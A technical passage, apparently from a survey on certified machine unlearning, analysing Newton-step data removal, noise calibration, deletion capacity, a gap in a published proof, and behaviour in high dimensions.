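√d · M m² L³ √(ln(1/δ)) / (μ³ n² ε) + m L² / (μn).

The first term accounts for the accuracy lost to noise, and the second for the accuracy lost to deletion even without noise. Suppose a model estimates the average of 1,000 coin flips, 500 of which are ones, and people delete 100 of the ones. Retraining on the remaining 900 flips gives 400/900 ≈ 0.444, although the best prediction for new flips is still 0.5. Sekhari and colleagues use one-sided deletions like these to prove that, for some problems, no unlearning algorithm can delete more than a certain fraction of the data and stay accurate, even with access to all the retained examples.

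### Deletion capacity

The deletion capacity, the number of examples that a procedure can delete before accuracy on new data suffers, also depends on ε and δ. For the Newton method, setting the noise term equal to a constant and solving for m gives

m of the order of n√ε / (d ln(1/δ))^(1/4).

For differentially private training, the capacity is of the order of nε/√(d ln(1/δ)). The Newton method therefore has an advantage when the certificate is strict (small ε) and when the model is large (large d). Tightening ε from 1 to 0.01 divides the capacity of private training by 100, but that of the Newton method by only 10.

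Sekhari and colleagues left a gap between the number of deletions that private training can handle and the number they proved impossible. Huang and Canonne (2023) closed it in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*. They showed that the deletion capacity for convex losses is of the order of nεα/√(d ln(1/δ)), where α is the permitted excess loss, and that a higher order is impossible for at least one convex loss. They state this limit for every method that stores only the model. However, they derive it from a lower bound for differentially private algorithms, and a method that uses the deleted examples need not be differentially private. For the Newton method, Sekhari and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on d^(1/4) can be improved. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) reports a higher capacity than earlier work for a method that avoids the Hessian.

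The Newton method's advantage depends on storing the Hessian, d² numbers that the company computed from the data it may later have to delete. Huang and Canonne regard stored side information as a privacy risk if there is a breach. The definition Sekhari and colleagues use does not address this risk because it compares only the released models.

A high capacity also does not mean that unlearning takes less computation than retraining. Retraining only has to match the loss guarantee of the noisy unlearned model, and a rough run of stochastic gradient descent may be precise enough for that. According to Sekhari and colleagues, retraining this way takes less computation than their algorithm when the larger of m⁵d² and m^(4+ω) exceeds μ⁴n²ε, where ω, the matrix multiplication exponent, is between 2 and 2.38. Ignoring constants, with n = 1,000,000 examples, d = 1,000 parameters and μ = ε = 1, this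 happens once m, the number of simultaneous deletions, reaches about 16. A company can retrain only if it has kept its training data.

### Noise in the training loss

Guo and colleagues choose a random vector b before training and add the term b·w to the summed loss, which adds b to the gradient at every point. This technique comes from differential privacy and is called loss perturbation or objective perturbation.

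Let G(w) be the gradient of the summed retained loss without the random term. At a retrained model the full gradient is zero, so G(w_r) + b = 0. After a Newton update, the full gradient is the gradient residual u, so G(w̃) + b = u. An observer who knows the retained data can compute −G from a released model and obtains

b from a retrained model, and

b − u from an unlearned model.

Without the random term, the observer would get zero from every retrained model and −u from the unlearned one, which would reveal the deletion. Even a short residual could identify the deleted example by its direction. With the random term, the observer has to detect a shift of length ‖u‖ in a random vector. The observer loses no information by looking at −G instead of the model, because the loss is strongly convex, so each value of −G corresponds to exactly one model.

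Theorem 2 of Guo and colleagues turns this into a condition on b. Let β be an upper bound on the length of the residual. If shifting b by at most β never changes its probability density by more than a factor e^ε in either direction, the theorem concludes that the densities of the unlearned and retrained models also differ by at most that factor. Theorem 3 applies this to two distributions:

- A density proportional to e^(−(ε/β)‖b‖) gives a certificate with δ = 0. The average length of b is dβ/ε.
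- Gaussian noise with σ = cβ/ε gives δ = 1.5 · e^(−c²/2), or equivalently c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)). The typical length of b is cβ√d/ε.

For 784 parameters and δ = 0.0001, these lengths are 784β/ε and about 123β/ε. Gaussian noise is preferred because it gives the shorter length. Its σ has the same form as the classical formula for output noise, with 1.5 in place of 1.25. The proof relies on the classical analysis, so the same restriction on ε applies.

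Adding the random term b·w to the loss shifts the trained parameters by roughly −H⁻¹b, where H here is the Hessian of the summed loss, so the parameters receive less noise in directions where the loss curves more. In one special case, perturbing the loss is the same as adding noise directly to the parameters. Redberg, Koskela and Wang (2024), in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*, consider a single example with the linear loss x·w and a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². The minimum is −(x + b)/λ, so if b is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the parameters receive Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/λ.

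### A budget for removals

The company has to choose σ before training, when it does not yet know which examples people will ask it to delete. Rearranging σ = cβ/ε gives the largest residual that this noise can hide:

budget = σε/c.

Each removal uses up some of the budget because the residual bounds add up over successive requests. When the next removal would exceed the budget, the company retrains on the remaining data with a new b.

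Take 10,001 training examples, λ = 0.01, and the values that Guo and colleagues use for logistic regression, C = 1 and γ = 1/4. Their bound on the residual after one removal is

4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)) = 4 · 0.25/(0.0001 · 10,000) = 1.

With δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.39. Choosing σ = 10 and ε = 1 gives a budget of 10/4.39 ≈ 2.28, enough for two removals. The sharper constants derived earlier lower the bound to about 0.19 and allow 11 removals with the same noise. To support 100 removals with the original bound, σ would need to be about 439.

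The bound of 1 needs a small correction because Guo and colleagues derive it for a loss without the random term. Their proof assumes that the size of the penalty gradient, λ‖w*‖, is at most C, but the random term raises this limit to C + ‖b‖/n. With 784 parameters and σ = 10, b has a length of about 280, so the residual bound rises by about 3% and the budget still covers two removals.

### A gap in the proof

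The proof of Theorem 2 computes the density of b − u by averaging the density of b over all values of u. That step is valid only if u is independent of b. But b influences the trained model w*, and the Newton step and its residual both depend on w*, so b determines u once the data are fixed. Guo and colleagues require only that the bound β be independent of b, which is a weaker condition.

Similar proofs in differential privacy contained a related error. Redberg and colleagues describe a "decade-old oversight" in the analysis of objective perturbation, which had ignored the dependence between the noise vector and the minimiser. Their repair works for generalised linear models, in which an example affects the loss only through a weighted sum of its inputs. According to *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime* (2024), most privacy proofs for objective perturbation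 need this assumption, even where they do not state it. There seems to be no published repair of Guo and colleagues' theorem. The counterexample and bounds that follow are original, unpublished analysis.

Theorem 2 is stated for any approximate minimiser whose residual has norm at most β, but it is false in that generality. One counterexample is a one-parameter model with an algorithm that chooses its output so that b − u equals b rounded to the nearest multiple of 2β. The residual is then at most β, as the theorem requires. But an observer who computes −G always gets an exact multiple of 2β from this algorithm and almost never gets one from a retrained model, so the observer can distinguish the two perfectly, whatever the distribution of b.

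For smooth losses, the Newton update's residual changes smoothly with b, unlike the residual in the contrived rounding example. If u changes at rate r as b changes, then b − u changes at rate 1 − r, and its density is the density of b divided by |1 − r|. Rounding is the extreme case in which 1 − r is zero almost everywhere. With d parameters, the determinant of a matrix of such rates replaces 1 − r. A correct proof has to bound this determinant as well as the ratio of the noise densities. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) splits the privacy loss into the same two parts for models that gradient descent has not trained to the minimum.

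For linear classifiers, the determinant does little harm if there is enough data. Suppose the total penalty stays at (Λ/2)‖w‖² when an example leaves the data. The deleted gradient then has length at most C, however large b is, and the Newton step has length at most C/Λ. Differentiating b − u with respect to b gives a product of two matrices. Each differs from the identity by a sum with one term per retained example, multiplied by an inverse Hessian. Each example of a linear classifier adds curvature only along its own input vector, so the singular values of this difference add up to at most

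κ = γ(n − 1)C/Λ².

If κ is below 1, the map from b to b − u is one-to-one and its Jacobian determinant lies between (1 − κ)² and e^(2κ), regardless of the number of parameters. In the worked example, Λ is about 100, which gives κ = 0.25 and adds at most 0.58 to ε. With ten times as many examples and the same penalty per example, the increase is at most 0.05. This correction fixes the guarantee for noise with density proportional to e^(−(ε/β)‖b‖), because a shift of length β in any direction changes that density by at most a factor of e^ε.

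Gaussian noise has a second problem, which is that its density ratio depends on the product b·u. For a fixed u, this product typically has size σ‖u‖. If the direction of u can depend on b, the product may be as large as ‖b‖‖u‖, or about σ√d‖u‖. This cannot happen in the differential privacy setting of Redberg and colleagues, where the shift always points along the input vector of a single example. A Newton residual combines the input vectors of many retained examples, so the same argument does not apply. A worst-case proof for 784 parameters would need σ to be at least about 28β/ε, more than six times the 4.39β/ε of Theorem 3. It is unknown whether real Newton residuals align with b closely enough to be harmful.

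Adding noise to the released parameters avoids both problems. For any fixed b, w̃ and w_r are two fixed points a bounded distance apart, so the argument for output noise applies without any assumption of independence. Redberg and colleagues do something similar for private training, stopping short of the minimum once the gradient is shorter than a chosen threshold and adding Gaussian noise to the result. In unlearning, output noise is enough on its own, so b is unnecessary.

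### Accuracy and speed in the 2020 experiments

Guo and colleagues tested the Gaussian version of loss perturbation on four datasets with δ = 0.0001, so the values of ε they report depend on the unrepaired proof, although the measured times and accuracies do not. In every case, they applied certified removal to a linear classifier, using either raw pixels or features extracted by a neural network.

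| Dataset and task | Input to the linear classifier | Training | One removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten 3s and 8s | Raw pixels | 15.6 s | 0.04 s |
| LSUN, ten types of scene | Features from a public image network | 124 s | 0.48 s |
| SST, positive and negative film reviews | Features from a public language model | 61.5 s | 0.07 s |
| SVHN, house-number digits | Features from a privately trained network | 1.5 hours | 0.27 s |

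On MNIST, a larger σ or a stronger penalty λ allowed more removals before retraining, because a larger σ raises the budget and a stronger penalty makes each residual smaller. Either change lowered accuracy. With the number of removals fixed at 100, a larger ε allowed less noise and improved accuracy.

The largest test used LSUN, with a million images. An ordinary classifier that supported no removals reached 88.6% accuracy, while one that supported more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1 reached 83.3%. A company using the second classifier would lose 5.3 percentage points of accuracy from the first day in return for being able to delete about 1% of its data without retraining. So many removals were possible only because the researchers computed the residual bounds from the actual data. On MNIST, bounds computed this way were several orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case bounds.

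On SST, the ordinary classifier reached 89.0% accuracy, and the researchers report that the method supports a large number of removals with a small loss of accuracy. A removal was almost 900 times faster than retraining. For both LSUN and SST, the certificate covers only the linear classifier, so the method cannot remove any of the billion Instagram pictures used to train the image network.

The SVHN experiment covered the case where no public network is available. The researchers trained the feature network with differential privacy, so that it needs no update after a deletion, and applied certified removal only to the final linear layer. The ε of the whole system is the sum of the two parts' ε values. The 1.5 hours in the table is the time to retrain the whole network, so the speed-up looks larger than it would against retraining the linear layer alone. For models that support ten removals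 at ε ≈ 0.1, training the entire network privately gave 22.7% accuracy, while private features with certified removal in the final layer gave 71.2%. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the final layer, which needs much less noise and can partly correct for the noise in the features.

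## Noise fitted to the data actually held

The worst-case error bound combines the largest gradient, the smallest curvature and the fastest-changing Hessian that any permitted dataset could have. A company that receives a deletion request holds one particular dataset, for which these quantities are usually much less extreme. In the one-dimensional example, the worst-case bound was 11 times the actual error, so the noise was 11 times larger than necessary.

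Computing the bound from the actual data avoids much of this waste. But a noise level computed from data can reveal something about those data, so the certificate holds only if the noise level depends on the right data.

### A residual bound computed from the data

For linear classifiers, Guo and colleagues derive a bound on the gradient residual that a company can compute for each request. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs of the n − 1 retained examples. Let g be the deleted example's gradient at w*, including its share of the penalty (Guo and colleagues call it Δ), and let s = H⁻¹g be the Newton step. The Hessian of the summed retained loss is

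H(w) = XᵀD(w)X + λ(n − 1)I,

where D(w) is a diagonal matrix. Its entry for example i is the second derivative of the prediction loss at that example's score, x_i·w.

The penalty's curvature is constant, so only D changes along the step. The gradient residual is therefore

∫₀¹ Xᵀ[D(w* + ts) − D(w*)]Xs dt.

Each entry of D changes by at most γ times the change in that example's score. Inputs have norm at most 1, so no score changes by more than ‖s‖. Multiplying the norms of the factors gives

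‖residual‖ ≤ γ · ‖X‖ · ‖s‖ · ‖Xs‖,

where ‖X‖ is the largest factor by which X can lengthen a vector.

We get the worst-case bound by replacing ‖X‖ with √(n − 1), ‖Xs‖ with √(n − 1)‖s‖, and ‖s‖ with 2C/(λ(n − 1)). Each replacement can greatly overestimate the actual value. In the earlier example with 10,000 retained examples and λ = 0.01, the worst-case step length was 0.02 and the residual bound was 1. Suppose the model gives the deleted example's correct label a probability of 95%, and the weights have norm 5. The prediction loss and the penalty then each contribute at most 0.05 to the gradient, so the step length is at most 0.001. If the retained inputs also have norm 1 and are spread evenly over 784 directions, ‖X‖² is about 12.8 instead of 10,000, and the bound falls from 1 to about 0.000003. The reduction is smaller for real images, which vary much more in some directions than in others.

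On MNIST, Guo and colleagues computed bounds several orders of magnitude below the worst-case ones, and the true residual they measured was far smaller still. They list a tighter analysis as an open problem. Part of the gap is easy to close by using the sharper constants derived earlier and by replacing ‖s‖ with the largest change in any retained example's score. A company that computes Xs already has the score changes. Alternatively, it can compute the residual itself in one pass over the retained data. Benarroch and colleagues used this residual when they tested the Newton method.

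The computed bound varies greatly between examples because it depends on the step s. When Guo and colleagues sorted the training digits by step length, the ten with the longest steps were oddly shaped 3s and 8s, and the ten with the shortest were typical ones. They suggest that the model tends to memorise details of outliers, which makes the outliers' influence easier to distinguish.

In this method, a smaller bound allows more removals before the budget runs out, but does not reduce the noise. The theorem requires a bound that is independent of the random term b, but a bound computed from w* depends on b. The total budget meets this requirement, and the company uses the computed bound only to choose between updating and retraining. However, if retraining draws a new b, that choice favours some values of b over others, which the proof does not account for. The effect is negligible when almost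 every b would lead to the same choice.

### Retain sensitivity

A company that adds noise after the update can choose σ when the request arrives, so it can fit σ to the data. Heinzler and colleagues fit it to the retained set alone. They hold that set fixed and consider every set of at most m examples that the company might have deleted from a larger dataset. The retain sensitivity is the largest distance between the updated and retrained models over all those deleted sets.

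An example with medians shows why this is allowed. Suppose a company publishes the median of some numbers between 0 and 100, and answers a deletion request by adding noise to the old median. In the worst case, deleting one number moves the median by 50. But if the retained numbers are 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, the median is 0 before and after the deletion, whatever number was deleted, so the retain sensitivity is zero and the company needs no noise.

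Differential privacy does not allow noise to be fitted to each dataset in this way, because the presence of noise can reveal whether a record is there. For example, the median of 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100 stays at 0 if any one number is added or removed, so a release with fitted noise would publish exactly 0. Removing one 0 leaves five numbers whose median would move to 50 if someone added another 100, so the release for those five would be noisy. In unlearning, the unlearned and retrained models share the retained set and therefore the same σ, so the standard proof still applies.

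The noise still has to be large enough for every possible deleted set. With the five numbers remaining, the old median was 0 if the company deleted a 0 and 50 if it deleted a 100. The company must add enough noise for the second case even when the first is true, because otherwise the amount of noise would reveal which number it deleted. Heinzler and colleagues point out that Gaussian noise much smaller than the retain sensitivity would fail to hide at least one possible request.

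For the Newton step, their bound replaces the worst-case curvature μ with μ_R, the smallest curvature of the retained loss over all permitted parameters:

‖w̃ − w_r‖ ≤ M m² L² / (2μ_R³(n − m)²).

The noise falls by a factor of (μ_R/μ)³, while M remains a global constant. In regularised logistic regression, μ comes from the penalty alone, and μ_R also includes curvature from the data in every direction. The researchers used random projection to compress MNIST images to between 15 and 50 features, because the original pixels leave some directions with almost no curvature. With a penalty strength of 0.001 and weights of norm at most 1, their formulas give a μ_R of about 0.006 for 15 features, which cuts the noise by a factor of about 200. For 50 features, the data add so little curvature in the weakest direction that the noise falls by only 11%.

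The accuracy test used a classifier that separated the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. With weak penalties, worst-case noise made the unlearned model's predictions nearly random, while noise fitted to the retained set kept its accuracy close to that of a retrained model. The difference matters because weak penalties often give the most accurate models before unlearning.

These results do not yet provide a method that takes less computation than retraining. The curvature of the logistic loss shrinks as scores grow, so μ_R depends on how large the weights can be. A penalty strength of 0.001 guarantees only that the weight norm is below about 37, and at a score of 37 the curvature is less than 10⁻¹⁵. To get a useful bound, the experiments started from the norm of the retrained model, which a company would have only after retraining. The company cannot use the original model's norm instead,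 because that depends on the deleted examples. Heinzler and colleagues leave computing such quantities efficiently to future work. Their method also requires access to the retained data, and its noise level may reveal something about the people in that data, whom the certificate does not protect.

### Noise fitted to the deleted example

Noise below the retain sensitivity must also depend on the deleted example, which requires a different guarantee. Benarroch and colleagues state theirs for one request at a time. They compute a noise level from the dataset and the deleted set, and use it in both runs being compared. One run starts from the model trained on the full dataset, and the other from the model trained on the retained set. The outputs of the two runs must satisfy the (ε, δ) condition for that request, and another request may use a different noise level.

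Noise can also be fitted to the data when unlearning uses gradient descent instead of a Newton step. At each training step, an example moves the model by the step size times the length of its gradient. Later steps never enlarge this displacement if the loss is convex, and they shrink it if the loss is strongly convex. The sum of the shrunken displacements bounds the distance between the original model and one retrained without the example. To unlearn the example, the procedure takes a few noisy gradient steps on the retained data, with noise proportional to this sum.

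Their main experiment predicts the depth of patches in indoor photographs, using ridge regression (least squares with a squared penalty) on features from a fixed image network. At ε = 0.1, the hardest of five patches chosen from across the full range of gradient lengths required 43 times as much noise as the easiest. For five patches from a narrower range that covers 93% of the data, the factor was about 10. The researchers also computed the noise level required for each of the 38,400 training patches. A uniform level high enough for all of them was 10.9 times the median, and only 1.1% of the patches needed more than half of that uniform level.

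In a second experiment, a linear classifier sorted 20,000 CIFAR-10 images into ten classes using features from the same network. The uniform level was 161 times the median level. The original model's test accuracy was 98.1%.

| Task | ε | Uniform noise | Noise fitted to the deleted example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, typical error | 0.1 | 24.1 m | 2.3 m (median request) |
| Depth, typical error | 1 | 3.0 m | 0.61 m (median request) |
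| CIFAR-10, test accuracy | 0.1 | 41.8% | 95.2% (average request) |
| CIFAR-10, test accuracy | 1 | 82.0% | 97.8% (average request) |

The true depths are below 10 metres, so an error of 24.1 metres makes the predictions worthless, and even 2.3 metres is poor. The CIFAR-10 results are much better because most images have tiny gradients once the classifier labels them correctly. The 173 training images it still mislabelled all needed nearly half the uniform noise or more. To check that the spread was real, Benarroch and colleagues retrained the classifier without each of eight images. The actual displacements varied by a factor of 2,000, and the bounds were only 1.3 to 2.6 times as large as the displacements.

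The spread in noise levels should be even wider for a Newton step on a non-quadratic loss. The step's error bound is proportional to the squared distance between w* and w_r, and therefore to the squared length of the deleted example's gradient. If two examples' gradients differ in length by a factor of 10, their noise levels would differ by a factor of 100.

### What the noise level reveals

The guarantee for a single request does not hide the noise level. When a company adds Gaussian noise to the released parameters, the result typically lies about σ√d from w_r, so anyone who can retrain on the retained data can estimate σ and learn roughly how strongly the deleted example influenced training. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a high noise level would suggest that the original model had misclassified the deleted image. An observer with two candidates for the deleted example could rule one out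 if deleting it would have required a noise level different from the estimate.

Benarroch and colleagues prove that no method can hide the noise level completely and keep the full reduction in noise. Suppose the company randomises the level, never going below what a deletion request needs, so that the levels for any two examples are indistinguishable with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. The hardest example always needs the maximum level, so every other example must receive that level at least e^(−0.1) ≈ 90% of the time.

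One proposal is to round the noise level up to one of a few values fixed in advance. In the depth experiment, seven levels cover the whole range. Each is twice the one below, so rounding at most doubles the noise, and the chosen level reveals less than three bits about the request. If two candidate examples share a level, the unlearned models are indistinguishable with parameter 2ε, as under an ordinary certificate. People with unusual records gain least from this scheme because few others share their level.

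### Noise that depends on direction

The size of the noise can also vary by direction to fit the data. Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, propose Gaussian noise with covariance σ²B⁻¹, where B = XᵀX for the retained inputs. This noise is small in directions where a slight change in the weights would alter many scores, and large in directions where the data hardly vary.

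The distance between two models here is ‖X(w − w′)‖, the combined change in the scores of the retained examples. Multiplying the parameters by the square root of B turns this into ordinary distance and gives the noise the same size in every direction, so the usual Gaussian proof applies. Both runs have the same retained set and therefore the same B, so the shape of the noise reveals nothing about the deleted examples. B must be invertible, which fails if the retained inputs do not vary at all in some direction.

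Suppose a model has two weights and B is diagonal with entries 10,000 and 100. The update misses the retrained model by 0.001 in the first weight and 0.01 in the second. Ordinary noise must be large enough to hide a distance of about 0.01 in both directions, although the first weight affects the scores much more. Direction-dependent noise gives the same certificate but disturbs the retained scores only a fifth as much.

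With δ = 0.0001 and ε close to 1, Doikov and Koloskova's formula sets σ to about 8.9 times the error bound, which is larger than necessary. After the change of coordinates, the exact condition for Gaussian noise applies, and it requires a σ of only about 3.2 times the bound. Their results are theoretical, so the effect on accuracy with real data remains to be measured.

### Replacing the global Hessian Lipschitz constant

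A global M has to be large enough for the point where the Hessian changes fastest, even if the update never goes near it. Doikov and Koloskova instead limit how fast the curvature changes in proportion to its current size. Their condition, called quasi-self-concordance, is

|ℓ‴(t)| ≤ Q · ℓ″(t) for every score t,

where Q is a constant (they write M). For squared loss, Q is 0. For logistic loss, the second derivative is p(1 − p) and the third is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), where p is the predicted probability, so Q = 1 is enough. The exponential loss e^t also has Q = 1, although its third derivative grows without limit and no global M exists.

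The condition means that the logarithm of the curvature changes at a rate of at most Q. Let r be Q times the largest change that the Newton step causes in any retained example's score. Each example's curvature then changes by at most a factor of e^r. If we insert this into the integral for the residual and measure a gradient v by √(vᵀH⁻¹v), we get

residual after the step ≤ ((e^r − 1 − r)/r) · gradient before the step.

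For small r, the fraction of the gradient that remains is about r/2. With logistic loss, if no retained score changes by more than 0.01, one Newton step removes at least 99.4% of the gradient. This estimate needs no global M and uses μ only to convert the remaining gradient into a distance.

Far from the minimum, a plain Newton step can still overshoot. Doikov and Koloskova prevent this by adding to the Hessian the matrix B, multiplied by Q and the length of the current gradient. The extra term shortens the early steps and vanishes near the minimum. In the earlier example with loss w²/2 + w³/6, a plain step from −0.9 landed at 4.05, past the minimum at 0. The condition holds with Q = 10 for w ≥ −0.9. With B = 1, the modified step from −0.9 goes to about −0.80, closer to the minimum.

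The method repeats these steps until the model is within a chosen distance Δ of w_r. With a squared penalty in the same data-based norm, the number of steps is at most of the order of

Q · √(mπ/(nμ)) + ln(mπ/(nμΔ)),

where π is the length of the average deleted gradient at w*, including the penalty. Only the logarithm contains Δ, so halving Δ, and with it the noise, adds a roughly constant number of steps. Each step requires another pass over the retained data and the solution of a linear system.

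Repeated steps also allow a safer stopping rule. A company could fix Δ before any request arrives, take steps until the measured gradient norm is below μΔ, and then add the noise for Δ. Under strong convexity, a gradient that small puts the model within Δ of w_r. If the company's value of Q were too small, the steps might converge slowly or not at all, but the certificate would remain valid. With the single-step bound, a value of M that is too small results in too little noise.

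## Convexity, bounded gradients, exact training and dimension

The worst-case error bound M m² L² / (2μ³(n − m)²) depends on the constants L and μ as well as M, and its proof assumes that training reached the minimum of the loss. The proof uses each assumption in specific steps, so we can work out what goes wrong without it.

### Strong convexity

Halving the strong convexity constant μ multiplies the noise by eight, because the proof uses μ to bound both the inverse Hessian and the squared distance from w* to w_r.

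Without strong convexity, there may be no retrained model for the update to approximate. Suppose a logistic regression with one weight is trained on a positive and a negative example, both with input 1. The trained weight is 0. If the negative example is deleted, the retained loss log(1 + e^(−w)) keeps falling as w grows, so it has no minimum. The Newton update moves the weight to 2, but retraining would keep increasing it for as long as it ran.

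A loss can also have infinitely many minima. This happens if two inputs of a linear model are equal in every retained example, because the predictions then depend only on the sum of their weights. The minimum that retraining reaches depends on where it starts. The loss has no curvature in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount, so H has no inverse.

A penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² solves both problems but reduces accuracy. If the best weights without a penalty have norm B, the penalty can raise the loss by up to μB²/2. In the accuracy bound of Sekhari and colleagues, the increase in loss from the noise is proportional to 1/μ³, so a stronger penalty reduces it. The μ that minimises the sum of the two increases is proportional to √(m/n), and so is the minimum itself. If all the strong convexity comes from a penalty, a hundred times as much data therefore lowers the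 total increase only tenfold. With a fixed μ, the increase from the noise would fall 10,000-fold, but the increase from the penalty would remain.

Sekhari and colleagues assume that every example's loss is strongly convex, but the proof uses only the curvature of the average retained loss on the line between w* and w_r.

### Bounded gradients

The derivation uses the gradient bound L to limit the slope of the retained loss at w* to mL/(n − m). Without this bound, a single record could move the model any distance. In the one-dimensional example with 100 training examples, deleting the example with z = 10.5 left the updated model 0.00455 away from the retrained one. With z = 21, the gap would be 0.0154, more than three times as large. A company that fixes its noise in advance therefore has to limit how extreme a record can be, for instance by scaling every input to a norm of at most 1.

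No loss can be strongly convex and have bounded gradients on all of space. For any two points u and v, strong convexity gives the first inequality below and the gradient bound gives the second:

μ‖u − v‖² ≤ (∇f(u) − ∇f(v)) · (u − v) ≤ 2L‖u − v‖.

Dividing by μ‖u − v‖ shows that u and v are at most 2L/μ apart. The two assumptions can hold together only inside a region of that width, so the parameters have to stay within it.

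Confining the parameters to a region creates a new problem if the minimum lies on the edge, because the gradient there need not be zero. Suppose the data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, the loss is (w − z)², and w is restricted to the range from 0 to 3. The unrestricted minimum is 4, so training stops at 3. Deleting 10 should move w to 2, but the formula that uses only the deleted example's gradient, −14, changes w by −14/(3 · 2), to 0.67. The result is wrong because the formula requires the four gradients to sum to zero, and at w = 3 they sum to −8.

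Penalised linear classifiers avoid this difficulty because the penalty keeps the norm of the trained weights at or below C/μ, where C again bounds the gradient of the prediction loss. The earlier bound L = 2C therefore holds at w*, the only point where it is needed for the proof.

### Exact minimisation

Training in practice stops when the gradient is small, not when it is zero. Let w* now be the model at which training stopped, and let G be the norm of ∇F there. The gradient of the retained loss is then

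∇F_r(w*) = (n/(n − m)) · ∇F(w*) − (1/(n − m)) · (sum of ∇f(w*, z) over the deleted set).

The usual update leaves out the first term. Early stopping also means that w* may start further from w_r. Carrying both effects through the proof gives

‖w̃ − w_r‖ ≤ M(mL + nG)² / (2μ³(n − m)²) + nG/(μ(n − m)).

With G = 0 this is the original bound. For a fixed G, the last term stays near G/μ however large the dataset is, while the original bound shrinks as 1/n². Larger datasets therefore require more precise training.

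In the earlier logistic regression with 10,001 examples and μ = 0.01, the bound after one deletion was 0.005 when M = 1/4 and L = 2. If training stops at a gradient of G = 0.00005, the first term rises to 0.0078 and the second adds 0.005. If retraining also stops at G, the reference model can be another 0.005 away from w_r. The noise would then have to cover about 0.018, more than three times the original bound, even though a gradient of 0.00005 looks like zero in most training logs.

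One pass over the retained data gives the true ∇F_r(w*) and removes the second term. A company without that data can get the same correction by storing ∇F(w*), a list of d numbers, when training ends.

### When parameters are as numerous as examples

The bound of order 1/n² on the error left by one Newton step assumes that M, L and μ are constants. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* that these quantities depend on n and d, and that the bound becomes useless when n and d grow in proportion.

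Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, explain the problem with ridge regression. They sum the losses. In the averaged form, each example's loss is

f(w, z) = (y − x·w)² + (λ/n)‖w‖²,

where x is the input and y the target. Its Hessian is 2xxᵀ + (2λ/n)I. The curvature is 2‖x‖² + 2λ/n along x, and only 2λ/n in the other d − 1 directions.

For the largest curvature to stay bounded as n grows, the inputs must have bounded length, say about 1. The squared lengths of the n inputs then sum to about n, spread over d directions. When d is close to n, each direction has a total curvature of about 2. The total penalty strength λ should be of similar size, because a much larger λ would outweigh the data. But then the strong convexity constant 2λ/n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Including the curvature of the data does not prevent this, since the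 average loss also has a curvature of only about 1/n in each direction.

This does not harm ridge regression, because its M is 0 and the Newton update is exact. Logistic regression has the same scaling but a positive M. Zou and colleagues insert μ of order 1/n, with M and L constant, into the lemma of Sekhari and colleagues, and the bound grows in proportion to m²n. With M = L = 1, μ = 1/n and n = d = 10,000, the bound on the error after one deletion is 20,000, whereas the weight vector has a length of only about 100 if each weight is about 1.

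The actual error is far smaller. Deleting one example moves the weights by a distance that stays roughly constant as n and d grow together, and the movement is roughly along the deleted input. But two random inputs of length 1 in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product of about 1/√d, so every other example's score changes by only about 1/√d. The curvatures therefore hardly change, and the Newton step's relative error is similarly small.

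Zou and colleagues turn this into a theorem for generalised linear models with Gaussian inputs and a strongly convex penalty. Up to logarithmic factors, the error is of order √(m³/n) after one step and m³/n after two. In their simulations with logistic regression, the one-step error changed with n at the predicted rate but seemed to grow as m instead of m^1.5. After two steps, the error fell as 1/d^1.5.

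These bounds hold with high probability over the data, so they give no guarantee for a small fraction φ of possible datasets. The guarantee is weaker than a worst-case certificate, which covers every dataset that satisfies its assumptions, because it also relies on how the inputs were generated. For datasets outside that fraction, it holds simultaneously for every deleted set of up to m examples.

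### One Newton step or two

Zou and colleagues conclude that one Newton step is not enough in this setting, even for a single deletion, but that two are. A few months later, Pandey and colleagues, who include three of the same authors, conclude that one is enough. Both papers use the same update and essentially the same error bound, but they differ in what the noise has to achieve.

Zou and colleagues require δ = 0, which Gaussian noise cannot achieve because its privacy loss is unbounded. They therefore add what they call isotropic Laplace noise to the parameters. Guo and colleagues used the same kind of noise for δ = 0, but added it to the training loss. For d parameters and an error bound Δ, the noise vector has a typical length of dΔ/ε.

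Pandey and colleagues introduce Gaussian certifiability. An unlearned model has to be at least as hard to tell from the reference as a single draw from a bell curve centred at ε is to tell from one centred at 0, both with standard deviation 1. For a test with false-alarm rate α, the detection rate may be at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Gaussian noise with σ = Δ/ε achieves exactly this, whatever the number of parameters, and its typical length is only √d · Δ/ε.

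With d = n and one deletion, a new input of length 1 is nearly perpendicular to the noise. The noise therefore changes the input's score by about the noise's length divided by √n, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Update and noise | Distance to hide | Length of the noise | Change in a new example's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, Laplace | 1/√n | √n/ε | 1/ε |
| Two steps, Laplace | 1/n | 1/ε | 1/(ε√n) |
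| One step, Gaussian | 1/√n | 1/ε | 1/(ε√n) |

With Laplace noise and a single update step, the damage the noise does to the model doesn't shrink toward zero as the dataset grows. A second step brings the updated model close enough to the retrained one to compensate for the longer noise vector. A Gaussian noise vector is shorter by a factor of √d, where d is the number of model parameters.

Zou and colleagues also found this pattern in simulations of penalised logistic regression with n = d and ε = 0.1. The noise added after one step overwhelmed the predictions, while two steps kept them close to those of the retrained model. They set the noise from measured distances to retrained models, which a company could do only by retraining. Their evidence against a single step is these simulations and a heuristic calculation, since their accuracy theorem gives only an upper bound on the loss of accuracy.

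Pandey and colleagues compared Laplace and Gaussian noise after one step, again with n = d, for ε = 0.75 and between 500 and 5,000 parameters. They measured the average difference in loss between the unlearned and retrained models on new examples. With Laplace noise, this difference stayed flat as d grew. With Gaussian noise, it fell roughly as 1/√d for 1, 5 and 10 deletions.

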